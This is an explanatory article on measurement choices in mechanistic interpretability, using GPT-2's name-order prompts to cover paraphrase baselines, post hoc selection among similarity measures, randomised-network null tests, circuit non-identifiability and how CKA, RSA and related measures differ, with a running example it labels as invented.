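# Choosing and Reporting Instruments When Comparing What Two Prompts Do Inside a Language Model

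## Comparing two prompts whose outputs match

A language model takes a text (the prompt) and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside the model produce those probabilities. One question they ask is whether a model that makes the same prediction for two different prompts uses the same computations for both. They have to choose how to measure this, and two reasonable choices can give opposite answers.

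*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compares two prompts that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". The first is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". The second swaps the first two names, so it begins "When John and Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the model must name the person who receives the bag. They write A for the receiver and B for the giver, so the first prompt with its answer is ABBA and the second is BABA.

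*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of how GPT-2 small does this task, used both orders and made its ABBA prompts by swapping the first two names in BABA templates. According to the 2024 paper, earlier work did not distinguish between the two orders, and a finer analysis shows subtle differences in how the model handles them. The question here is whether differences like these amount to a different route.

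### The parts of a model that researchers measure

GPT-2 small passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds another vector to it. This running total is the residual stream. An activation is any number or vector that the model computes while processing the prompt. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last token position (the word "to" in the Mary prompts) after the final layer.

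Attention heads are components within a layer that carry information from one position to another. For the model to predict "Mary" after the word "to", some head must carry the name there from earlier in the sentence. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split it into the outputs of the heads and other components that wrote to it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use this split in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* to trace which earlier components caused a given head to attend where it did.

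Single components are often hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that one neuron or attention head tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common workaround is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The set is called a feature dictionary, and each direction is a feature.

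A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out some behaviour. Many circuit-finding methods rely on activation patching, in which a researcher records an activation while the model processes one prompt, inserts it while the model processes another, and checks whether the output changes. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the average output of certain heads on prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is" and inserted it into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which do not state any task. The model then gave the capital more often, which is evidence that those heads help cause the answer.

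### What counts as a match

The simplest rule for matched outputs is that both prompts have the same most probable next token. The rule ignores how probable that token is. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that a model whose probability for "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 has changed its prediction without changing its answer. A divergence between the two next-token distributions registers such shifts. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible tokens $k$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

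$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

and the Jensen–Shannon divergence makes it symmetric by comparing each distribution with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the second quantity ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a value of about 0.021, so the pair counts as matched under a tolerance of 0.05 but not under 0.01.

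*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that two distinct prompts almost surely never produce exactly the same next-token distribution. Researchers who report matched outputs therefore have to state how much difference they allow.

A claim that two prompts' outputs match also has to state which tokens were compared. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the model's prediction is whichever of the two names in the prompt has the higher score, with ties going to the receiver. Under that rule, the model got 640 of 60,000 prompts wrong. The rule is convenient but ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so two prompts can match even if the most probable next token after one of them is "the". Correct outputs also don't necessarily match, since a model may be right to complete one prompt with "Mary" and another with "Kelly".

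Matching the outputs matters because the answer itself affects the activations. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) shows that training pushes the vector at each position toward the next token. In its probing test, the next token was 15 to 20 percentage points easier to recover from these vectors than from attention values. So a prompt answered "Mary" and one answered "Kelly" will have different activations at the last position even if the model used the same procedure on both, and a difference found there may reflect only the two names.

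Wrong answers can also distort the comparison. Yang, Li and colleagues compared prompts that describe a task in words with prompts that only give examples of it. They looked for heads whose output, decoded into words, names the task (such as "cities" for a question about capitals). Among prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, the two styles shared on average 73% of these heads. Prompts that failed activated the heads less strongly, so if the comparison had included them, part of the measured difference between the styles would have come from whether the model answered correctly.

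Matching removes these two explanations. It says nothing yet about the route.

### The choices that make up an instrument

An instrument is a complete measuring procedure, and a reading is the result that one instrument gives for one comparison. To build an instrument for the Mary prompts, a researcher has to settle:

- what to record, for example the residual stream or the output of a single attention head;
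- the layer at which to record it;
- the token position;
- whether to compare the raw activations, or to rewrite them first with a feature dictionary (and which one), or to trace a circuit for each prompt (and by which method, with which settings);
- the similarity measure, the rule that turns two sets of activations into one number for how alike they are.

The researcher also chooses the set of prompts and how closely the outputs must match. A specification is one full set of these choices, for instance "residual stream, last position, layer 12, cosine similarity, 100 prompt pairs, same top token".

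The choice of token position affects what is being compared. The second word is "Mary" in one prompt and "John" in the other, so comparing the prompts at that position compares the receiver with the giver. Comparing "Mary" with "Mary" instead compares two different places in the sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats ABBA and BABA prompts as two separate datasets for this reason. The last position avoids the problem because "to" has the same position and role in both prompts, but a reading taken there may miss a difference that arose at the names and disappeared by the end.

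### Why some difference is guaranteed

A researcher who records the residual stream at "to" in both prompts will find that the two activations differ, as they would for practically any two texts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that distinct prompts almost surely lead to distinct vectors at the last position in a standard language model.

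The argument is short enough to follow. Fix two prompts $s$ and $s'$, write $\mathbf r(s;\theta)$ for the final vector at the last position when the model has weights $\theta$, and consider

$$h(\theta)=\lVert \mathbf r(s;\theta)-\mathbf r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

This function is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. It is also real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because every building block of the model is. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of inputs with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of producing a collision, and the last step of the proof shows that training by gradient descent keeps that probability at zero.

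The theorem treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round, so its application to real models rests partly on experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, on several models. No two vectors coincided. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. Hu and colleagues based their result about output distributions on the same theorem.

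A small exception is that activations are identical at every position before the two texts first diverge, such as "When" in the Mary prompts, because these models process text from left to right. Everywhere else, we know the activations differ before measuring them, so a measurement that only confirms this gives no information about routes.

### Paraphrases as the baseline

A better question is whether an ABBA prompt and a BABA prompt differ more than two ABBA prompts that say the same thing in different words. The difference within a condition is the baseline, and a measured difference between conditions means little without it.

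Work on model outputs shows that a paraphrase baseline can change the conclusion of a comparison. Yang, Levy and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first alone is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. When they re-examined a published analysis of how gender and writing style affect medical triage decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed an effect larger than that of paraphrasing.

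The size of the paraphrase matters too. On one triage question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. A fair baseline therefore edits about as much text as the comparison of interest. Swapping "Mary" and "John" changes two words, so a suitable paraphrase also changes two, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed the bag to".

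Running the same prompt again is no substitute for a paraphrase baseline. In the triage study, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the model's own sampling variability, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the paraphrase baseline. Repeating the prompt would be even less useful for activations, because the same prompt gives the same activations apart from rounding, so any difference between two prompts would stand out against a baseline of roughly zero.

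The evidence so far concerns answers. Direct evidence that internal readings need the same treatment is thinner, though it points the same way. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) put one counting instruction to Llama-3.2-3B in five phrasings, two of which led to the correct answer, 10. Just before layer 26, the residual stream decoded to 10 under one of these two phrasings and to 8 under the other. This is one instruction on one model, but it shows that internal states can differ when outputs match and only the wording changes. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits*, the baseline seems to depend on the model, since circuits group by name order in GPT-2 small and by surface wording in Pythia-160M.

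The baseline also has to come from the same layer as the reading. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote computer code in ways that keep its meaning and compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations before and after. Similarity varied by layer, and for most rewrites it peaked in the middle layers and dropped again at the last. A similarity that is normal at the last layer could therefore indicate real divergence in the middle layers.

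*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) shows how a baseline can support one finding and weaken another. The study compared the written reasoning that models give for the same question in different languages, keeping only cases where both answers were correct, and added a control in which both versions were English paraphrases. The steps agreed more closely between two English versions than across languages in 272 of 337 questions, so the extra divergence does come with the change of language. Across languages, between 50.5% and 64.6% of the response pairs that scored in the top quarter for overall similarity fell outside the top quarter for step-by-step similarity. But the figure was still 41.2% to 60.0% between two English versions, so most of that mismatch comes from the two measures and very little from language. Sun and colleagues studied visible text and make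 no claim about internal computation, but their design can be applied directly to it.

For activations it looks like this. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the ABBA and BABA prompts of pair $i$, let $x_i'$ and $y_i'$ be paraphrases that keep the name order, and let $d$ be the difference that some instrument measures between two prompts. The quantity of interest is the excess

$$\Delta_i = d(x_i,y_i)-\tfrac12\big[d(x_i,x_i')+d(y_i,y_i')\big].$$

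If the average of $\Delta_i$ is clearly above zero, name order changes the activations more than rewording does. Some similarity measures return one number for the whole set of prompts. With those, the researcher subtracts the baseline number from the comparison number and estimates the uncertainty by resampling the prompt pairs.

Paraphrases are imperfect controls because, as Yang, Levy and colleagues concede, a rewording may shift the meaning slightly, which inflates the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. An excess near zero therefore means that the instrument detected no difference between the two conditions beyond what rewording produces, though the model could still reach the matching outputs by different routes.

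### A running example

The following study and all its results in later sections are invented to make the arithmetic of choosing instruments concrete.

A researcher has a 24-layer language model and 100 matched prompt pairs, each with an ABBA prompt and a BABA prompt that use the same names. A pair counts as matched if both prompts have the same most probable next token and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions is at most 0.02. The shift from 0.95 to 0.85 would slightly exceed this limit. Every prompt also has a paraphrase that keeps the name order, changes two words and meets the same tolerance.

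The researcher records the residual stream at the last token position after each layer and compares the two conditions with four similarity measures: cosine similarity averaged over pairs, centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Procrustes distance. Four measures at 24 layers make 96 readings, each with its own paraphrase baseline. The researcher also has three feature dictionaries, A, B and C, all sparse autoencoders for layer 12. Each dictionary gives one more reading, the share of active features that the two prompts in a pair have in common.

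## How choosing the instrument after the results produces false findings

The researcher in the running example has 96 readings of the same 100 prompt pairs. Suppose that name order changes the activations no more than rewording does, at every layer and under every measure, so the true excess is always zero. Because 100 pairs are only a sample, the measured excesses will still scatter around zero, and a few will look large. If the researcher picks one of these and writes "CKA at layer 17 shows that the model handles the two name orders differently", the finding is false even though the measured number is reported correctly.

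Post hoc selection is choosing a specification after seeing its results or those of the alternatives. It doesn't require dishonesty, and researchers often do it without noticing.

### Running many analyses and reporting one

To describe how an analysis can depend on its data, Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a test as $T(y;\phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ is the set of analytic choices. If the researcher fixes $\phi$ before seeing the data, a test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm in 5% of the studies where there is no effect. They call it fishing when a researcher computes $T(y;\phi_j)$ for many choices $j$ and reports the best result. Someone who computes all 96 readings and publishes only the largest is fishing.

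Choosing the instrument after seeing the results can feel like good judgement. If cosine similarity shows no difference and CKA shows a clear one, the researcher may decide that CKA is more sensitive. Gelman and Loken, citing Humphreys and colleagues, describe the same reasoning in social science. A researcher infers, perhaps correctly, that the measure with the significant result is the least noisy, and then wrongly rests the conclusion on that measure alone. Even when there is no real difference, one measure will show a larger difference than the others by chance, and the researcher can mistake this for greater sensitivity.

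### Forking paths

Forking paths are analytic choices that would have gone differently had the data looked different. A researcher can have this problem even after running only one analysis. Suppose the researcher draws a scatter plot of the activations at each of the 24 layers, notices that ABBA and BABA prompts form separate clusters at layer 17, and computes CKA only there. With another sample of prompts, the clusters might have separated best at layer 9, and the researcher would have computed CKA there instead. Gelman and Loken write such an analysis as $T(y;\phi(y))$, because the choices $\phi$ are a function of the data $y$.

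If the scatter plots rank the layers in the same order as CKA would, the single test gives false alarms as often as picking the largest of 24 readings would. Other data-dependent choices are harmless, such as dropping a prompt because it contains a typing error, which leaves the false-alarm rate at 5% as long as typing errors are unrelated to the size of the excess. How much a choice raises the rate depends on how closely the information that guided it is related to the result.

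Gelman and Loken discuss two psychology studies published in the same journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy compared women on days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with women on all other days, and reported that the first group wore red or pink more often. Durante and colleagues compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported opposite shifts in voting intentions among single and married women. When criticized, Beall and Tracy replied that days 6–14 were standard in their field. Gelman and Loken accept that they weren't searching for a comparison that worked. But they argue that if the days Durante and colleagues left out had spoiled the pattern, Beall and Tracy could have left them out too, and sincerely believed they were following the only convention. Interpretability has similar conventions. A researcher can easily defend using the middle layer, the last layer or the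 layer that earlier work used.

In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, an economics student asks why forking paths aren't just multiple testing. The arithmetic is much the same, but a researcher who ran 96 tests can list them and correct for them, while one who ran a single test chosen after seeing the data would have to list the tests they would have run on different data.

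A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Gelman and Loken point out that calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data. If the analysis would have changed, the usual p-value is no longer that probability. They are still sympathetic to the argument that an analysis should follow the data because a paper should report what researchers found, not what they expected.

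### Undisclosed flexibility

How much selection misleads a reader also depends on what the researcher discloses. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the effect of leaving analytic choices open and reporting only what worked. They simulated experiments that started with two groups of 20 observations, all drawn from the same normal distribution, so there was no real effect to find. For each kind of analytic flexibility, they simulated 15,000 experiments, ran a set of analyses that a psychologist might plausibly try on each one, and counted how often at least one analysis reached p < 0.05.

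| What the simulated researcher may do | False-positive rate | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures (correlation 0.5) or their average | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6 |
| Control for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.4 |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.6 |
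| The first two freedoms together | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| The first three together | 30.9% | 7.2 |
| All four together | 60.7% | 18.2 |

The last column gives the number $m$ of independent tests that would produce the same rate, using the formula $1-0.95^m$. The three tests in the first row are correlated, so they count as about two independent tests. With all four freedoms, a researcher is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist.

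Simmons and colleagues also did this with real people. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and adjusted for the age of each student's father. The students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, with p = 0.040.

The 60.7% applies when no effect exists and the researcher uses all four freedoms. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how often psychologists study real effects and how many of these freedoms they use. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) recounts that the article shook psychology because it suggested that most published results could be false positives, but the simulation can't establish that.

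Simmons and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose every variable they collected and every condition they ran, including those that failed. In the Mary study, the researcher would report that there were 96 readings, and readers could discount the best one accordingly. Disclosure helps less with forking paths, because the researcher who chose layer 17 from scatter plots has only one test to list. Preregistration addresses that case more directly by fixing the analysis before the results are known.

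### The arithmetic for 96 readings

If the 96 readings were independent and each had a 5% error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

$$1-0.95^{96}\approx 0.993 .$$

The 96 readings aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar residual streams and all four measures use the same activations. If they carry the same risk of a false alarm as 10 independent readings, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$, still eight times the nominal 5% rate.

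Selection also exaggerates the size of the effect. If there is no real difference, each measured excess divided by its standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of $m$ such draws tends to grow with $m$.

| Independent readings | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average largest excess, in standard errors |
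|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 24 | 71% | 1.95 |
| 96 | 99% | 2.49 |

If only one reading were taken, an excess of 2.49 standard errors would have a one-sided p-value of about 0.006, which most readers would take as strong evidence. With 96 independent readings and no real difference between the prompts, the largest excess would average about 2.49 standard errors by chance.

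The average largest value grows slowly with the number of readings $m$, because it can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard errors however the readings are correlated. Going from 1 reading to 10 adds about one and a half standard errors, and going from 10 to 96 adds less than one more. So trying even a few instruments produces a good part of the inflation.

### Why more prompts remove only part of the problem

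An estimand is the exact quantity that an instrument would measure with unlimited data. Write reading $j$ as

$$R_j=\theta_j+\varepsilon_j ,$$

where $\theta_j$ is its estimand and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise from having a finite sample of prompts. If the excess varies between prompt pairs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in an average over $n$ independent pairs has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. A researcher who picks the largest $R_j$ may be picking a large $\varepsilon_j$, a large $\theta_j$, or some of both.

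Using more prompts reduces the error that comes from picking the layer with the largest result. Suppose the excess in cosine distance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompt pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each layer's mean is 0.01, and the largest of 24 independent layer means is about 0.02 on average, even if no layer has a real excess. With 10,000 pairs, it is about 0.002 on average.

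Suppose the true excess is 0.03 at layer 17 and zero at layer 6. With 10,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.028 to 0.032 at layer 17 and from about −0.002 to 0.002 at layer 6. A researcher who can choose the layer can report either that name order matters or that it doesn't, and adding more prompts makes both reports look more precise. Each report is correct about the excess at its own layer, but it is a mistake to present either one as the answer to whether the model used the same route.

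Fresh prompts help distinguish the two kinds of selection. The researcher can choose the layer using 50 of the pairs and measure the excess on the other 50. If layer 17 stood out by luck, its excess will tend to shrink toward zero in the second half. If its true excess is larger, the result will tend to persist, but a reader who sees only that result still won't know about layer 6. Multiverse analysis addresses this by reporting the other readings as well.

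Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem if real differences were large, samples were large and measurement error was small. Interpretability researchers can often get close to those conditions, because a template yields thousands of prompts in seconds and rerunning a prompt adds almost no noise. But with the noise nearly gone, most of the disagreement between readings comes from differences in their estimands, so a researcher who selects among the readings is mainly choosing an estimand.

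Significance tests also become a weak safeguard. With 10,000 pairs, an excess of only 0.003 is three standard errors above zero, so an instrument with even a trivial real excess will pass. Every true effect in Simmons and colleagues' simulation is zero, so their false-positive rates reflect selection on noise and not the effects of selecting an estimand.

### Selecting for "same route"

A 5% significance test limits false claims of a difference but not false claims of sameness. A researcher who hopes that the model uses one general procedure for both name orders can search for an instrument that shows no difference just as easily as another researcher can search for one that shows a difference.

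Suppose that name order does change the route and that each reading has an 80% chance of detecting the change. This researcher needs only one reading that misses it. With 10 independent readings, the probability of at least one miss is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Even if each reading has a 95% chance of detecting the change, the probability is about 40%, the same as the probability of at least one false alarm among 10 readings when there is no difference. Small samples make a miss easier to find because each reading is less likely to detect the change.

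A non-significant result is weak evidence of sameness anyway. A better procedure is to state beforehand the largest excess that would count as negligible, and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the limit is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10, as above, this takes at least 385 pairs even when the measured excess is zero, so the researcher's 100 pairs couldn't support the claim. But this procedure guards only against noise. A researcher who chose layer 6 after seeing all the layers would still pass it with enough pairs, and a reader would conclude that name order makes no difference anywhere in the model.

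### The dead salmon and the randomised network

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that judging visualisations by eye invites cherry-picking. They cited experiments by Adebayo and colleagues on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Many methods for making these maps produced nearly identical results after the researchers reset all of the network's weights. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

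*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this into a general argument. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many regions without correcting for their number.

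The 2025 paper produces the same kind of false finding in BERT, a language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers gave the network 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. At every layer, they took the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some of these correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at p < 0.05, even though the network had learned nothing. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) also predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy.

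The correlations come from searching across layers and components, and according to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The probe, by contrast, probably succeeds because different words still produce different vectors in a random network, so it can detect "wonderful" and "dreadful" without the network having computed anything about sentiment.

For cases like this the paper proposes comparing the trained network with randomised ones. The researcher:

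1. chooses a score for the explanation, such as the probe's accuracy, and computes it on the trained network ($T_{\text{obs}}$);
2. gives $B$ copies of the network new random weights, runs the whole method on each, and records the scores $T^{(b)}$;
3. computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 randomised copies ($B=100$), the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. On 1,000 IMDb sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For Pythia-160M, another language model, the researchers made copies that kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. By the final layers, a probe for the locations of places did clearly better on the trained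 model than on these copies.

In the Mary study, the researcher would take all 96 readings on randomised copies of the 24-layer model. If those copies showed an equally large excess, the architecture and the wording of the prompts would be enough to explain it. The test has some limits here, however. A random network has no reason to continue either prompt with "Mary", so the rule for matched outputs doesn't carry over. The test is also open to post hoc selection. If the researcher tests only the largest of 96 readings, the simplest correction requires a p-value below 0.05/96, or about 0.0005, and reaching that takes at least 1,919 random networks. (Putting each random network through the same search for its largest reading needs far fewer.)

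Getting a higher reading from the trained model than from a random network also shows only that training affected the reading. To test whether the trained model treats two kinds of prompt differently, the researcher needs another null. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two other nulls to test whether a direction in a model's activations carries the identity of a cue. One refits the direction after shuffling the labels, to see whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect. The other draws a random direction with the same covariance as the real activations, to see whether any typical direction would do. Label shuffling suits the Mary study well because each pair comes with two paraphrases, so the researcher can randomly reassign which two of the four prompts count as ABBA and recompute the excess on the trained model.

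### Is non-identifiability the root cause?

A question is non-identifiable if several incompatible answers fit the data equally well, no matter how much data the researcher collects. An early version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* called non-identifiability the common root cause of the field's false findings. The revised version separates four kinds of failure and calls non-identifiability the deeper issue among them.

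In its worked example, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only $A$, only $B$, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Asking for the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. The example has no noise, so there are no chance findings for a multiple-comparisons correction to remove.

A method that stops at the first sufficient circuit can lead a researcher to report a false difference between prompts or miss a real one. Suppose a model runs both pathways, $A$ and $B$, on ABBA and BABA prompts. The method may return $A$ for one prompt type and $B$ for the other, and the researcher will report different routes. If $B$ works only on ABBA prompts, $A$ alone is still sufficient for both types, so the method may return $A$ twice. The researcher will then report the same route for both and miss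 the second pathway.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many explanations that tied with perfect scores on the same trained network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It was small enough that they could enumerate every candidate circuit, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly. They also tested two different algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network's activations that scored perfectly on the standard causal test, including at least one for each algorithm.

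The claim is well supported for circuits, at least in small networks, but it explains the other failures less well. The revised paper attributes the BERT demonstration to estimation error combined with a mismatch between what the researchers measured and what they would claim. The false positives in Simmons and colleagues' simulation come entirely from noise, since the true effect there is always zero.

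The 96 readings in the Mary study are identifiable too. For example, average cosine similarity at layer 12 has one true value for a given population of prompts, and measuring enough prompts will reveal it. It is still unclear whether that value bears on the claim about routes, but the researcher can reduce this uncertainty by defining "same route" more exactly.

Non-identifiability also leads to false findings only through how results are selected and disclosed. A researcher who finds 85 perfect circuits can report all 85 without saying anything false, but presenting one of them as the model's mechanism is an error.

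Further experiments can also distinguish between circuits that fit equally well. In the two-node example, forcing $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 makes the real system output 1. A circuit containing only $B$ would output 0, so it is ruled out. Doing the same to $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$, leaving the circuit with both. This works because we know where the two pathways are. In a large network, finding the interventions that would separate redundant pathways is still an open problem, according to the paper.

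## Choosing the similarity measure and the prompt set

The four similarity measures in the Mary study can disagree even with unlimited prompts, because each is sensitive to some differences between activations and not to others. The formulas show which differences affect each measure, so a researcher can choose one that suits the question before collecting results. The prompts need to be chosen just as carefully, because none of the measures corrects for a poor set of prompts.

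### Five measures and what each disregards

The 100 ABBA activations from one layer form a matrix $X$, with a row for each prompt and a column for each dimension. The BABA activations form a matrix $Y$ in the same order, so row $i$ of both matrices comes from pair $i$. Both matrices have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the matrices after subtracting each column's mean. The definitions below follow *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), except for cosine similarity, which is standard.

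**Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(x_i,y_i)=\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activations regardless of their lengths, and the researcher averages it over pairs. The average can be high merely because all the activations share a large component. For example, if every activation contains the same vector of length 3, plus a part of its own of length 1 at right angles to everything else, any two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 even though their own parts have nothing in common.

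The other four measures compare how the prompts are arranged relative to one another.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** takes the distance between every two ABBA prompts, does the same for the BABA prompts, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S(D_X,D_Y).$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation, so only the order of the distances affects the result. The researcher still has to choose a distance measure, such as Euclidean or cosine.

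**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c\rVert_F\,\lVert Y_c^\top Y_c\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if the researcher rotates either set of activations or multiplies it by a constant. Directions along which the prompts vary most dominate the score.

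**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X_c-Y_cQ\rVert_F,\qquad Q^\top Q=I.$$

Rotation makes no difference to it. Overall size does, unless the researcher first scales both matrices to the same norm.

**Mutual k-nearest-neighbours (mKNN)** finds the $k$ prompts closest to prompt $i$ in each condition, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share they have in common:

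$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

It depends on which prompts are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes compare how points are arranged relative to one another because a dimension in one network has no counterpart in another network or in a brain recording (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026, *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*). The Mary prompts are compared in the same model at the same layer, so they do have shared coordinates, which these measures discard.

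Suppose swapping the names adds one fixed vector to every activation. Subtracting the column means removes that vector, so CKA is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. RSA and mKNN with Euclidean distance are also 1. Of the five measures, only cosine similarity would normally change. But later attention heads could use the added vector, and that is the kind of difference in route the researcher is looking for. It therefore makes sense to include at least one measure that compares activations in their original coordinates, such as cosine similarity or plain Euclidean distance.

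### One prompt pair or a set

Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the overlap between dictionary features work on a single pair of prompts. The other four measures need a set of prompts, and on a very small set they can return a number that does not depend on the activations.

With one pair, centring leaves only zeros, so CKA is undefined (zero divided by zero). With two pairs, CKA is always 1, because the two rows of each centred matrix are equal and opposite. mKNN is also always 1, because each prompt has only one possible neighbour. Procrustes compares only how far apart the two prompts are in each condition. RSA needs at least three pairs, and three pairs give only three distances to rank.

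RSA scores remain coarse when there are only a few rows. Five rows give ten distances, and Khaous and Wisniewski calculate that the score can then change only in steps of about 0.012. In their data, four different models got the same score.

Researchers therefore can't use CKA to make claims about a particular ABBA prompt and its partner. It supports claims about the set as a whole, and it doesn't show which pairs were responsible for the result.

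### A case where two measures disagree

This example uses four ABBA prompts, the BABA version of each, and a paraphrase of each that keeps the name order. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume each activation is a single number.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| BABA | −2 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | −5 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Each row already averages zero, and with one number per prompt, CKA is the squared correlation. It is $32^2/(40\times40)=0.64$ for ABBA against BABA and $44^2/(40\times52)\approx0.93$ for ABBA against the paraphrases.

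With $k=1$, mKNN is the fraction of prompts that keep their nearest neighbour. Among the ABBA prompts, 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are 3 and 4. The name swap exchanges the values of 1 and 2, and those of 3 and 4, so every prompt keeps its neighbour and the score is 1. The paraphrases bring prompts 2 and 3 close enough to become each other's nearest neighbours. Only prompts 1 and 4 keep their original neighbours, so the score is 0.5.

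| Measure | ABBA and BABA | ABBA and paraphrase | More similar to ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| RSA (Euclidean) | 0.45 | 0.82 | Paraphrase |
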